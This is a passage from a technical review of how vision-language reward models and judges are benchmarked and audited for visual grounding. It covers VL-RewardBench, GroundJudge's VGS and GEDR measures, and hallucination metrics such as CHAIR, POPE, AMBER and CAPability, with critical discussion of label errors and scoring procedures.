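Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to leave easy pairs out of *VL-RewardBench*. They had four small vision-language models judge pairs from existing preference data and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. People then removed unclear cases, which left 932. The team also added 318 pairs on reasoning. Stronger models wrote the answers for these, and GPT-4o drafted the labels, which people then checked.

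The filter removes pairs that a small model can solve from superficial cues, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, because their error rates exceeded 67% on pairs about whether objects exist and what they are, compared with 41.8% on reasoning pairs. But only the non-reasoning pairs went through the filter, which would probably make them harder for similar models whatever skill they tested.

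Results also depend on whether the judge compares two answers or scores each one separately. When Khanbayov and Kurban had judges score answers separately, GPT-4o reached 79.9%, against a published 65.4%, and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from about 38% to 76.6%. They left these figures out of their main results because the procedures differ. One likely reason for the jump is that Li and colleagues had selected pairs on which models failed when comparing answers side by side.

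*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports 70.0% on VL-RewardBench for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, averaged over the three types of task. That was the highest result as of January 2025.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 is newer and has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three of the tasks involve judging images that a model has generated or edited, and only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, is mainly about judging text that refers to an image. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) report in *MJ1* that their trained judge averages 77.0% across the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro averages 76.3%. On the reasoning task, Gemini 3 Pro scores higher, at 79.5% compared with 76.4% for MJ1. Khanbayov and Kurban put people above 90% on this benchmark, so a clear gap between these judges and people remained in March 2026.

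*VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which tests how well a model judges single reasoning steps. Its problems come from five sets of questions, mostly visual mathematics. According to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), people labelled every step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The usual measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, so a model cannot score well by approving everything. *VRPRM* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 69.2. Some papers instead pool all the steps into a micro-F1, which is not comparable with macro-F1.

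| Benchmark | Task | Size | High score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 1,250 pairs | 70.0% (January 2025) | Agreement between annotators: κ = 0.70 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Pick the better of two outputs, which may be text or images | 4,000 pairs | 77.0% (March 2026) | Over 90% accuracy |
| VisualProcessBench | Mark each step as right or wrong | 2,866 solutions, 26,950 steps | 69.2 macro-F1 | |

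Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when annotators always agree. The VL-RewardBench annotators had a κ of 0.70, which means they agreed well but not perfectly, so even a very good judge might score below 100%.

The human labels in VisualProcessBench matter because the scorers tested on it often learn from a different kind of label. In VisualPRM's training data, a step counts as correct if at least one sampled continuation from it reached the right final answer. In a solution that counts the café's empty chairs, the false step "A dog lies under the table" could easily pass, because the dog does not affect the count. VRPRM's training labels come from the same kind of estimate, and people did not check them. A step scorer trained this way learns which steps can still lead to a right answer, including some that make false statements about the image.

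### Can the scorer point to the error?

A judge may reject a flawed caption because of the error or merely because of the style. Localisation tests check which by requiring the judge to locate the error.

*HalLoc* tests whether a model can identify which words in a text are wrong. It contains 155,953 texts, 15,154 of them for testing, with errors that GPT-4 inserted into correct answers, instructions and captions. The errors imitate mistakes that models tend to make. For example, the text for a picture with a glass window and a shelf may get the error "glass shelf", because models often attach a property to the wrong object. Other errors are wrong answers that LLaVA 1.5 or InstructBLIP had given. This makes the errors more realistic than TLDR's text-only edits, although GPT-4 still chose where to put them. People checked 100 samples from each of three subsets and found that 91% of the planted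 errors were really false.

HalLoc trains HalLocalizer, a small detector that reads the text and image together and gives each word a probability for each of four error types. The table shows its F1 scores when it runs without help from a larger vision-language model.

| Subset | Average length | Share of words that are wrong | Object | Attribute | Relation | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
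| Short answers | 1 word | 91% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Instructions | 7 words | 28% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Captions | 58 words | 5% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The short answers are a poor test of localisation because 91% of their words are wrong. When all error types count as one, the best version of HalLocalizer scores 0.95 on them, but flagging every word would score the same. Captions are a much better test, and on them HalLocalizer scores 0.71, compared with only 0.17 when LLaVA's own token probabilities are used to detect errors.

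A detector may find a planted error without using the image, because the wrong word may also look odd in its sentence. In a small experiment, HalLoc added noise to the parts of the image that showed correctly described objects, or to the whole image for words about the scene. At the strongest setting, the average probability of hallucination rose from 19.7% to 20.8%. HalLoc interprets this rise as a sign of gradual, sensible uncertainty. It could equally mean that the detector makes little use of those regions, unless the noise was so mild that the objects were still easy to recognise.

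*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) also tests whether a model can locate the evidence in the image. The model receives an image and one sentence, and must explain in its own words what is wrong and draw a box around the region that shows it. The test set has 5,606 sentences on 2,569 images, with real errors from eight models that either write captions or generate images from captions. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotators' box reaches a threshold, and GPT-5 grades the explanations.

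| Model | Boxes correct, IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | Explanation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.5% | 14.7% | 4.2% | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 62 |
| InternVL3.5 30B | 23.5% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 52 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 54 |
| Baseline trained on GAVEL | 42.6% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 58 |

GPT-5 explains errors fairly well but rarely puts the box in the right place. Its explanation score may be too high, because GPT-5 graded its own explanations. Its boxes are about the right size on average, so the problem is mostly their position. GPT-5 may have guessed the error from the text, but it may also have seen the green awning and drawn the box badly. For some errors, the right region is also debatable. If the text wrongly mentions a dog under the table, the evidence against it is an empty patch of floor,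 and annotators have to decide how much of the floor to include.

Training on 35,249 human-labelled sentences raised the share of correct boxes at an IoU of 0.5 from 12.1% to 30.2%, but raised the explanation score only from 54 to 58. Explaining an error and locating it therefore seem to be partly separate skills. On sentences without any error, InternVL3.5 8B scored 82 and GPT-5, the better explainer, scored only 58. GPT-5 was thus more likely to find fault where there was none, which in a reward model would penalise true claims.

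### Changing the image while keeping the text

A more direct way to test whether a judge uses the image is to change the image and leave the text alone. The simplest change is to blank the image, but this can mislead because some judges evidently react more to a missing image than to a wrong one. Khanbayov and Kurban found that four proprietary judges changed their verdict on 77% of items when the image was blank, but on only 57% when it was a picture from another item. Four open models showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdict on 24% of items with a blank image and 41% with a picture from another item.

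Their audit, GroundJudge, makes a smaller change that reverses the truth of a single claim. With the café, it would work as follows.

1. Take a correct chain of reasoning that includes "The awning is green".
2. Make a copy in which this claim reads "The awning is red", with everything else still consistent.
3. Edit the photograph so that the awning really is red. Also save the original photograph again in a way that changes the file but not what it shows.
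4. Ask the judge to score both texts with the original photograph, and the false text with each new version.

A judge that uses the image should reject "The awning is red" at first and accept it after the edit. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) measures how often this happens:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-saving.

The second term removes changes unrelated to the awning. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. VGS does not measure accuracy, because a judge that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would also score 1.

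The second measure, GEDR, uses only the original photograph. It is the share of cases in which the judge scores "The awning is green" above "The awning is red". A judge without access to the image should do this at most half the time if both colours are equally plausible.

### Why a low VGS can be a false alarm

VGS alone cannot distinguish a judge that misreads the image from one that never uses it. Suppose the edit leaves the awning a dull reddish brown and the judge still classifies it as green. Its verdict on "The awning is red" stays the same, so VGS counts this as a failure to use the image, even though the judge did use the image and got the color wrong.

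Khanbayov and Kurban show how to separate the two, assuming that the judge reads one attribute from the image, here the colour, and that its verdict depends only on whether this reading matches the text. They also assume that the two texts are equally plausible and that a misreading of the original never gives the planted value.

Let π₁ be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly and π₂ the share of edited images. On the original, the judge scores "green" above "red" exactly when it reads green, so GEDR = π₁. Its verdict on "red" changes exactly when it reads the edited awning as red, so the first term of VGS is π₂. If u is the share of verdicts that change after re-saving, then VGS = π₂ − u and

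GEDR − VGS = (π₁ − π₂) + u.

The gap between the two scores therefore consists of missed edits (π₁ − π₂) and unstable verdicts (u). VisualPRM-8B, the step scorer from VisualPRM, has an average GEDR of 0.85 and an average VGS of 0.57. Missed edits account for 0.25 of the 0.28 gap, and unstable verdicts for the other 0.03. The model read about 85% of the original images correctly but only about 60% of the edited ones.

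These are the averages for all nine judges over four datasets.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Gap | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
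| InternVL3 8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

VGS ranges from −0.01 to 0.70. The only recent frontier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores highest, which suggests that judges have improved. The only trained reward model comes second, although it is small and learned from the outcome-based labels described above.

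A rule that any VGS below 0.20 means the judge ignores the image would conflict with GEDR in six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The most extreme case is Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA, where each item shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for that state's capital. Llama scored the true version above the false one every time (a GEDR of 1.00), but its VGS was 0.00.

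According to the paper's appendix, Llama's VGS was zero because its scores rarely crossed the threshold between "accept" and "reject" after the edit. The formula counts this as missing every edit, but Llama's average score did change, from 8.2 to 6.5, so a model can use the image and still get a VGS of zero. If those scores belong to the planted claim, they moved in the wrong direction, since the edit makes that claim true.

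Llama's perfect GEDR also overstates how often it read the map correctly, which is what the formula requires GEDR to measure. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked the judges directly what the image showed, Llama's accuracy on these maps was 0.86 below its GEDR, or about 14%. Perhaps choosing between two capitals is much easier than naming the highlighted state.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Two of the four datasets are very small, with 22 items from ScienceQA and 16 from MathVista. Khanbayov and Kurban base their main conclusions on the other two, ChartQA with 100 items and HallusionBench with 104. On these two, GEDR was higher than VGS for every judge, by 0.32 on average. They noticed this pattern before they worked out the theory, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, which held on all four datasets.

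One of the assumptions fails on HallusionBench and MathVista, where each claim has only two possible values, so a judge that misreads the original value always reads it as the planted one. The split into missed edits and unstable verdicts is then only approximate. The averages in the table, including those for VisualPRM-8B, mix datasets where the formula applies with datasets where it does not. On ChartQA, which avoids the problem, VisualPRM-8B has a GEDR of 0.69 and a VGS of 0.54, and the whole gap is due to missed edits.

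The text alone can also reveal the answer. In early versions of the ScienceQA items, judges without the image could spot the false capital because it was not among the answer choices. After two rounds of repairs, some judges still reached a GEDR of 0.64 without the image, but there were so few items that this could be chance.

If judges missed edits because they could not see them, larger edits should be easier to notice and so raise VGS. Khanbayov and Kurban changed the height of bars in charts by different amounts, but for three of four judges VGS did not rise with the size of the change. The missed edits may therefore not have been too small to see. A judge may also detect a change but still follow its expectation, as many models do with the boy's sum of 110.

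The audit provides little evidence about ordinary photographs. The team tried to include them by recolouring objects in pictures from GQA, but people accepted only 70% of the edits, below the team's minimum of 95%. The remaining images are mostly charts, maps and other items with answers that a program can verify. A judge that notices a change in a bar chart may still miss a changed awning in a photograph.

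A better score also did not mean better choices in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban had judges pick the best of several answers to chart questions. VisualPRM-8B chose an answer with a visual error in 42% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a much lower VGS and GEDR, did so in only about 10%. Across eight judges, neither measure reliably predicted these errors. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend reporting both measures, which is sensible because GEDR takes no extra work and catches some false alarms, but neither replaces testing the judge on its actual task.

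### Checking the visual facts before scoring

Three recent methods are meant to make judges rely more on the image. All three first turn the image into text that the judge can compare with an answer.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, describe EVPV, which checks the visual facts that a reasoning step depends on. The policy must write these facts next to each step, for example "the radius is 2", or mark the step as needing none. A separate model reads the image once and makes its own list of measurements and relations. The method then gives each of the policy's facts a support value p between 0 and 1, depending on how well it matches that list.

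The overall reliability r is the geometric mean of these values, so one clear mismatch pulls it down sharply. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a geometric mean of only 0.34. A step that depends on the image then receives

R = σ(β(r − τ)) · R₀,

where R₀, between −1 and 1, is the step scorer's original score, τ is a threshold and β sets how abruptly the factor changes. With τ at 0.5 and β at 10 (both invented here), a reliability of 0.34 gives a factor of 0.17, and a score of 0.8 falls to 0.14. Steps that need no visual facts keep their scores.

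The factor moves both positive and negative scores towards zero. A false claim that the scorer had correctly given −0.8 would now get −0.14. This makes sense if an unreliable reading of the image casts doubt on every judgement, but it also weakens correct rejections. Reliability also applies to the whole solution, so one misread fact affects every visual step.

Wang and colleagues tested EVPV on VisualProcessBench with general judges and with their own step scorer, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

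| Judge | Macro-F1 alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |

Their own scorer reached 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM-8B. But the reliability factor can't explain these gains, because this benchmark counts a step as correct if its score is above zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. With EVPV switched on, the judges also received the list of extracted facts, and this must be what helped them. Without the list, the team's own scorer fell from 67.5 to 62.1.

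Qwen3-VL 235B gained the most, and it had also written the training examples for the model that extracts the facts. It had correct solutions to work from when writing them, so it did not have to find the facts unaided. Even so, the result fits Zou and colleagues' finding that a model may have more information about an image than it uses when judging.

The same tests give some idea of how much a step scorer depends on the image. The scorer reached 54.9 with the list of facts but no image, and 48.2 with neither. Removing both lowered the score by 19 points in total, far more than the few points that judges lost on VL-RewardBench. Part of this loss may have occurred because the scorer had not trained on inputs with these parts missing. One way of deleting facts from the list lowered the score to 35.8 even with the image present.

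The reliability factor can matter when the scorer picks the best of eight solutions, because then the size of each score counts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list. (Their own overall figures are lower and do not match the average of the six.)

| Policy | One solution | Best of 8, VisualPRM | Best of 8, EVPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
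| InternVL2.5 26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

EVPV did better than VisualPRM on average, but for the two smaller policies it was clearly worse on MathVerse-VO, whose questions appear only inside the image (29.5% versus 35.8% for the smallest policy). The two scorers also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the visual check. Because the policy writes its own checklist, it can leave out a fact that it got wrong.

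MJ1 applies a similar idea to comparing two answers. The judge has to write its reasoning in a fixed order:

- what each image shows
- what each answer claims
- whether each claim fits the observations
- how the answers compare on the criteria for the task
- a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, with no ties

Kumar and colleagues put the observations first because models attend less to the image as their text gets longer. By the time an ordinary judge gives its score, it may be relying mostly on the text it has already written.

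This order alone raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3-VL 30B on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 62.4% to 66.2% for image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% for reasoning. Each test used 500 pairs, so the reasoning gain is eight or nine pairs and could be due to chance.

Training made a much larger difference. Kumar and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on written examples, then used GRPO with rewards for the right format, the right choice and consistency. For the consistency reward, they swapped the two answers and the matching parts of the judge's notes, then checked that the judge's preference swapped too. Average accuracy rose from 58.5% for the original model to 77.0%, and accuracy on reasoning rose from 57.3% to 76.4%. They did not train a version without the fixed order, so most of the gain could come from the 70,000 training examples or from the consistency reward, which mainly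 stops the judge from favouring whichever answer comes first.

They also tested the untrained model with the right images, with images from other items and with a grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance in the last two conditions. The drop is weaker evidence that the model looks at the image than it seems, because half the items were about image editing. In those items the answers are themselves images, so replacing the images also removes the answers to be judged.

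Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, a method in which the judge corrects both answers against the image and then compares the originals with the corrected version. In the park example, the corrected text would say that the name is not visible, so the invented name would no longer look like a useful detail. They report that BIRCH reduces informativeness bias by up to 17% and improves performance by up to 9.8%.

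All three methods depend on the first reading of the image. If EVPV's extractor, MJ1's observations or BIRCH's corrected answer describe the green awning as red, the later steps will favour the false claim. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for EVPV by corrupting the extracted facts, and the scores fell steadily as they corrupted more. Khanbayov and Kurban did not include MJ1 in their audit, so we do not yet know whether its verdicts follow changes in the image more closely than those of the model it started from.

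## How is the trained model's grounding scored, by people and by machines?

A reward model that uses the image can still train a poor policy, so researchers also test the policy's outputs. Most of the results above come from four automatic tests.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Whether a caption names common objects that are absent | Attributes, counts, positions, omissions and unlisted objects |
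| POPE | Whether a model answers correctly when asked if an object is present | Everything except the presence of objects, and errors the model makes unprompted |
| MMHal-Bench | How many answers to 96 questions contain a hallucination | Small differences between models |
| AMBER | Which objects a caption invents and how many real ones it covers, plus yes-or-no questions | In the caption part, false claims about real objects |

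### CHAIR: counting invented objects

Older measures compared a caption's wording with captions written by people, so a caption could score higher despite mentioning an object that wasn't in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes two models' captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. One said she was sitting on a bench that wasn't there, and the other mentioned only the woman and the phone. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, gave the false caption 0.87 and the true one 0.54.

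CHAIR instead looks for COCO's 80 object types and their synonyms, so "woman" counts as a person. It uses both COCO's object labels and people's captions to decide whether each object is in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed the captions because COCO labels only dining tables, while people also call a coffee table a "table". They needed the labels because people often leave objects out of their captions.

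There are two scores:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all listed objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

Suppose a model describes the café like this: "A woman sits at a table under a red awning. A dog lies beside four empty chairs." CHAIR counts four objects: a person, a table, a dog and chairs. Only the dog is absent from the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/4, or 25%. One of the two sentences names an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 50%. The awning is actually green, there are only three chairs, and the caption leaves out the queue, but none of this affects the scores. If the caption had stopped after its first sentence, both scores would be a perfect 0.

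The meaning of CHAIRₛ has changed since 2018, when a caption was usually one sentence of about nine words. Papers such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) now ask models for detailed descriptions and score each caption as a whole, so the café caption would score 100%. The score therefore depends heavily on length. If each object mentioned had a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an invented one, as would 54% of captions with 15. Rohrbach and colleagues found invented objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, while LLaVA 1.5's rate is above 50%. This difference doesn't show that LLaVA is worse than the models of 2018.

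Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately did not count omissions, because they regarded captions as summaries. They also tested whether CHAIR helps predict how people rate captions. Five models captioned 500 images, and three annotators scored each caption from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with these scores was 0.28, and adding CHAIRᵢ raised it to 0.32. Invented objects evidently matter to people, but even the combined measure predicts their ratings poorly.

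### POPE: asking about objects

POPE tests models with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE's three versions differ only in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

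The main score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct "yes" answers, FP counts "yes" answers about absent objects and FN counts "no" answers about present ones. F1 therefore penalises missing a real object as much as accepting an absent one.

Similar F1 scores can hide large differences in hallucination. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models. Averaged over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B accepted 217 of 1,500 absent objects as present, while Ovis2-8B accepted only 76. But InternVL missed 98 real objects and Ovis missed 210, so their F1 scores were almost the same, at 90.1 and 90.0. Someone who wanted to avoid invented objects would do better with Ovis, although InternVL ranked first.

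### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE's correct answers come from COCO's labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or a matter of definition.

| POPE's answer | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random objects | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, common objects | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, objects that often appear together | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

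COCO's annotations labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and omitted people behind glass. Other cases are unclear, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

These errors limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. Across the three versions, 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels are wrong, so a model that read every photograph perfectly would get at most 94.5% accuracy, even if every unclear case were counted in its favor. On the version with random objects, the limit is 95.2%. TITA's reported accuracy of 96.1% is higher than both limits. It may come from a version of POPE with other images, but if it comes from this one, some of the model's answers must have matched wrong labels.

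Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the unclear questions and scored the same answers again. The table shows average F1 scores and ranks for six of the 17 models.

| Model | F1, original | Rank | F1, corrected | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 | 2 | 94.1 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 |
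| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

The wrong labels favoured models that readily answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, compared with 44% for InternVL2.5-78B, which was often marked wrong for correctly answering that an object was absent. Training against hallucination tends to make a model more cautious, so the original labels may hide part of the benefit of this training. The wrong labels also make gains of about a point hard to interpret, since the top 12 models were within 1.4 points of each other.

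*SpecLook* (2026), which describes a system that accepts some answers after a single view of the image, shows how few real errors may remain once the labels are corrected. By POPE's original labels, 234 of these early answers were wrong, but RePOPE's corrected labels show that 137 of those were right and 41 were unclear. With the corrected labels, 98.0% of all the early answers were right, though these are probably the easier questions. Wrong labels can also hide a real gain. The correction widened SpecLook's lead over an earlier method on the hardest version of the benchmark from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the model it was paired with.

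Correcting POPE does not make it harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models already get more than 90% right on both present and absent objects. POPE is therefore close to saturated for current models, and a high score is no longer very informative. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but more difficult absent objects.

The other older tests leave more room. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, still hallucinated in about 40% of its MMHal-Bench answers before SCAPO training.

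### MMHal-Bench, AMBER and the advantage of saying less

For MMHal-Bench, papers usually report the average grade GPT-4 gives and the share of answers with a hallucination. The questions cover more than objects, but there are only 96, so each answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. If half the answers contain a hallucination, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 49% for their method, PSRD, and 50% for Octopus, the next best method of its kind, which is a difference of one answer.

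AMBER's caption test reports coverage alongside hallucination, which makes it easier to tell whether a model has improved or merely describes less. Zhang and colleagues list results for many methods applied to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, including HSA-DPO, another method that trains on preferences.

| Model or method | Mentioned objects that are invented | Captions with a hallucination | Objects covered |
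|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, unchanged | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| HSA-DPO | 2.1% | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 2.9% | 16.0% | 50.2% |
| PSRD | 3.9% | 20.1% | 48.2% |
| Reward-guided decoding (Mañas and colleagues) | 4.4% | 21.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |

A much smaller share of captions contain a hallucination for the small LLaVA trained with HSA-DPO than for GPT-4V. But HSA-DPO's captions cover less than half of the objects, while GPT-4V's cover about two thirds, so GPT-4V has many more chances to make a mistake.

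All five methods in the comparison that fine-tuned LLaVA on outside annotations reduced coverage as well as hallucination, though sometimes only slightly. RLAIF-V cut the share of invented objects by 63% and coverage by less than a point, so naming fewer objects cannot explain most of its gain. This coverage score includes only objects, so the captions may still have lost colours, counts or positions. Mañas and colleagues' method, which can reward recall directly, raised coverage while reducing invented objects.

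### Scoring correctness and coverage together

Newer tests cover more than objects. *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPability, a test with nearly 11,000 images and videos. It covers 12 properties, nine of which apply to still images, including the number, colour and position of objects, the scene, the camera angle and any written text.

Listing every fact in an image would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues test one per image. For objects, three vision-language models list what they find, another model merges the lists, and the team picks one item at random. People check the resulting facts, and Liu and colleagues put the accuracy of the final labels above 97%. GPT-4 Turbo then compares the policy's caption with the chosen fact and decides whether the caption gets it right, gets it wrong or does not mention it. The scores are

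precision = right / (right + wrong)

recall = right / all images

and F1, their harmonic mean. Suppose two models each caption 100 images whose chosen fact is the number of some object. These figures are invented.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not mentioned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40% | 53% |
| Cautious | 20 | 1 | 79 | 95% | 20% | 33% |

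The cautious model makes fewer errors and has higher precision, but the detailed one has a higher F1 score because it gives twice as many correct counts.

Real models show the same pattern. GPT-4o's precision for relations between objects is 90.4%, but its recall is only 55.7%. Averaged over all properties, Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most precise model at 79.3%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro has a higher F1 (66.8 against 63.6) because it mentions more.

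A model can have low recall even when it can identify the details missing from its captions. Liu and colleagues also turned the facts into direct questions and checked how often a model answered correctly but got the same fact wrong in its caption or left it out. They call this "know but cannot tell". It happened for 31% of GPT-4o's correct answers overall and 55% of its correct answers about how many objects there were. A reward for coverage could therefore improve captions without improving perception, and a high POPE score doesn't guarantee a good caption.

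GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were two of the three models that helped list the objects for CAPability, so the test leaves out any object that all three missed. This may bias the test towards these two models, which are also among the top scorers. The test also selects objects at random, so a trivial object counts as much as an important one. The scoring is fairly stable, since precision and recall varied by only about one point when Liu and colleagues ran the judge five times on the same captions.

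The test is not saturated either. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 96.8 for written text but only 48.5 for numbers of objects.

### Using a human caption without treating it as complete

ClaimDiff-RL's diagnostic test uses captions that people wrote for 160 images from public benchmarks. Each policy describes the same images in 200 to 300 words. Gemini 3 Pro Preview first lists the differences between the policy's caption and the human one, then checks the image wherever the policy's caption contradicts the human one or adds details.

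Suppose a person wrote, "A woman sits at a table under a green awning. A waiter stands in front of her. A long queue waits at the door." The policy generated, "A woman sits at a table under a red awning. There are three empty chairs, and a dog lies under the table."

| Difference | Type | Check against the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The awning is red, not green | Contradiction | False | Hallucination |
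| Three empty chairs | Extra detail | True | No penalty |
| A dog under the table | Extra detail | False | Hallucination |
| No waiter | Missing fact | None | Omission |
| No queue | Missing fact | None | Omission |

The policy gets two hallucinations and two omissions. A simple comparison with the human caption would also have penalised the chairs, which are really there.

If the judge cannot tell whether a detail is true, the test does not count it as a hallucination, so the test undercounts claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts. The test can also overcount omissions, because the judge doesn't check missing facts against the image. If the person had mistakenly mentioned a bicycle, the judge would still count an omission against a policy that correctly left it out.

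### How far to trust the diagnostic test

Human experts confirmed 87% of the Gemini labels they checked. The other 13% matter less for comparing two policies than for judging a single caption, because similar error rates for both policies largely cancel out. Suppose the judge finds 2.0 hallucinations per image for one policy and 1.5 for another. The gap would disappear if about 30% of the first policy's labels were wrong but only 7% of the second's. A judge biased against one policy's style could produce such a difference, but the bias would have to be large. The experts checked only the labels Gemini produced, so their check does not show how many hallucinations Gemini missed.

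ClaimDiff-RL also compares Gemini with GPT-5.2 as judges on 480 captions, three for each of 160 images. The Spearman correlation between their counts would be 1 if both judges ranked the captions in the same order and 0 if their rankings were unrelated. It was 0.537 for hallucination counts and 0.334 for omission counts. These correlations are weak enough that one judge's count for a single caption means little. An average over 160 images is more dependable because random disagreements partly cancel out.

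The correlations don't establish the paper's conclusion that its main results do not depend on one judge. How closely two judges agree on individual captions doesn't determine whether they agree on which policy is better. Reporting GPT-5.2's average counts for each policy would test the conclusion more directly.

The judges also agreed less about the two policies trained with claim-based rewards. The correlation between the judges' hallucination counts was 0.651 before reinforcement learning and about 0.46 and 0.45 for these two policies. ClaimDiff-RL suggests that this is because the remaining errors are subtler, but the correlation could also fall because counts vary less when there are fewer errors. Either way, agreement on the starting model overstates how reliable the judges are on the trained ones.

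Finally, the human caption changes how many errors the judge finds. These results are for the same captions from one policy.

| | With human caption | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per image | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Omissions per image | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Images with a hallucination | 111 | 77 |

Switching from the first procedure to the second could lower the reported number of hallucinations by 36% without any change in the policy. Counts from papers that use different procedures are therefore not comparable, and a reported gain is credible only if both policies were scored with the same procedure. The human caption seems to help the judge notice things to check, but the prompts also give different instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

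Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If hallucinations were scattered across images at random, an average of 1.5 per image over 160 images would have a margin of error of about ±0.2. A gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but a gain of 0.5 probably would not be.

### Why omissions are harder to judge

A judge can check "The awning is red" by looking at the awning, but has to decide what the caption should have mentioned to find an omission. One judge may reasonably expect the caption to mention the queue, and another the menu on the wall. The number of omissions also depends on how facts are divided, since a missing "long queue at the door" could count as one omission or three.

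A human caption partly solves this problem by giving both judges the same list of details to start from. In ClaimDiff-RL, the correlation for omissions rose from 0.284 without the caption to 0.334 with it. The improvement is small, and the list reflects one person's choices and may be incomplete. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) found that even expert annotators sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o described.

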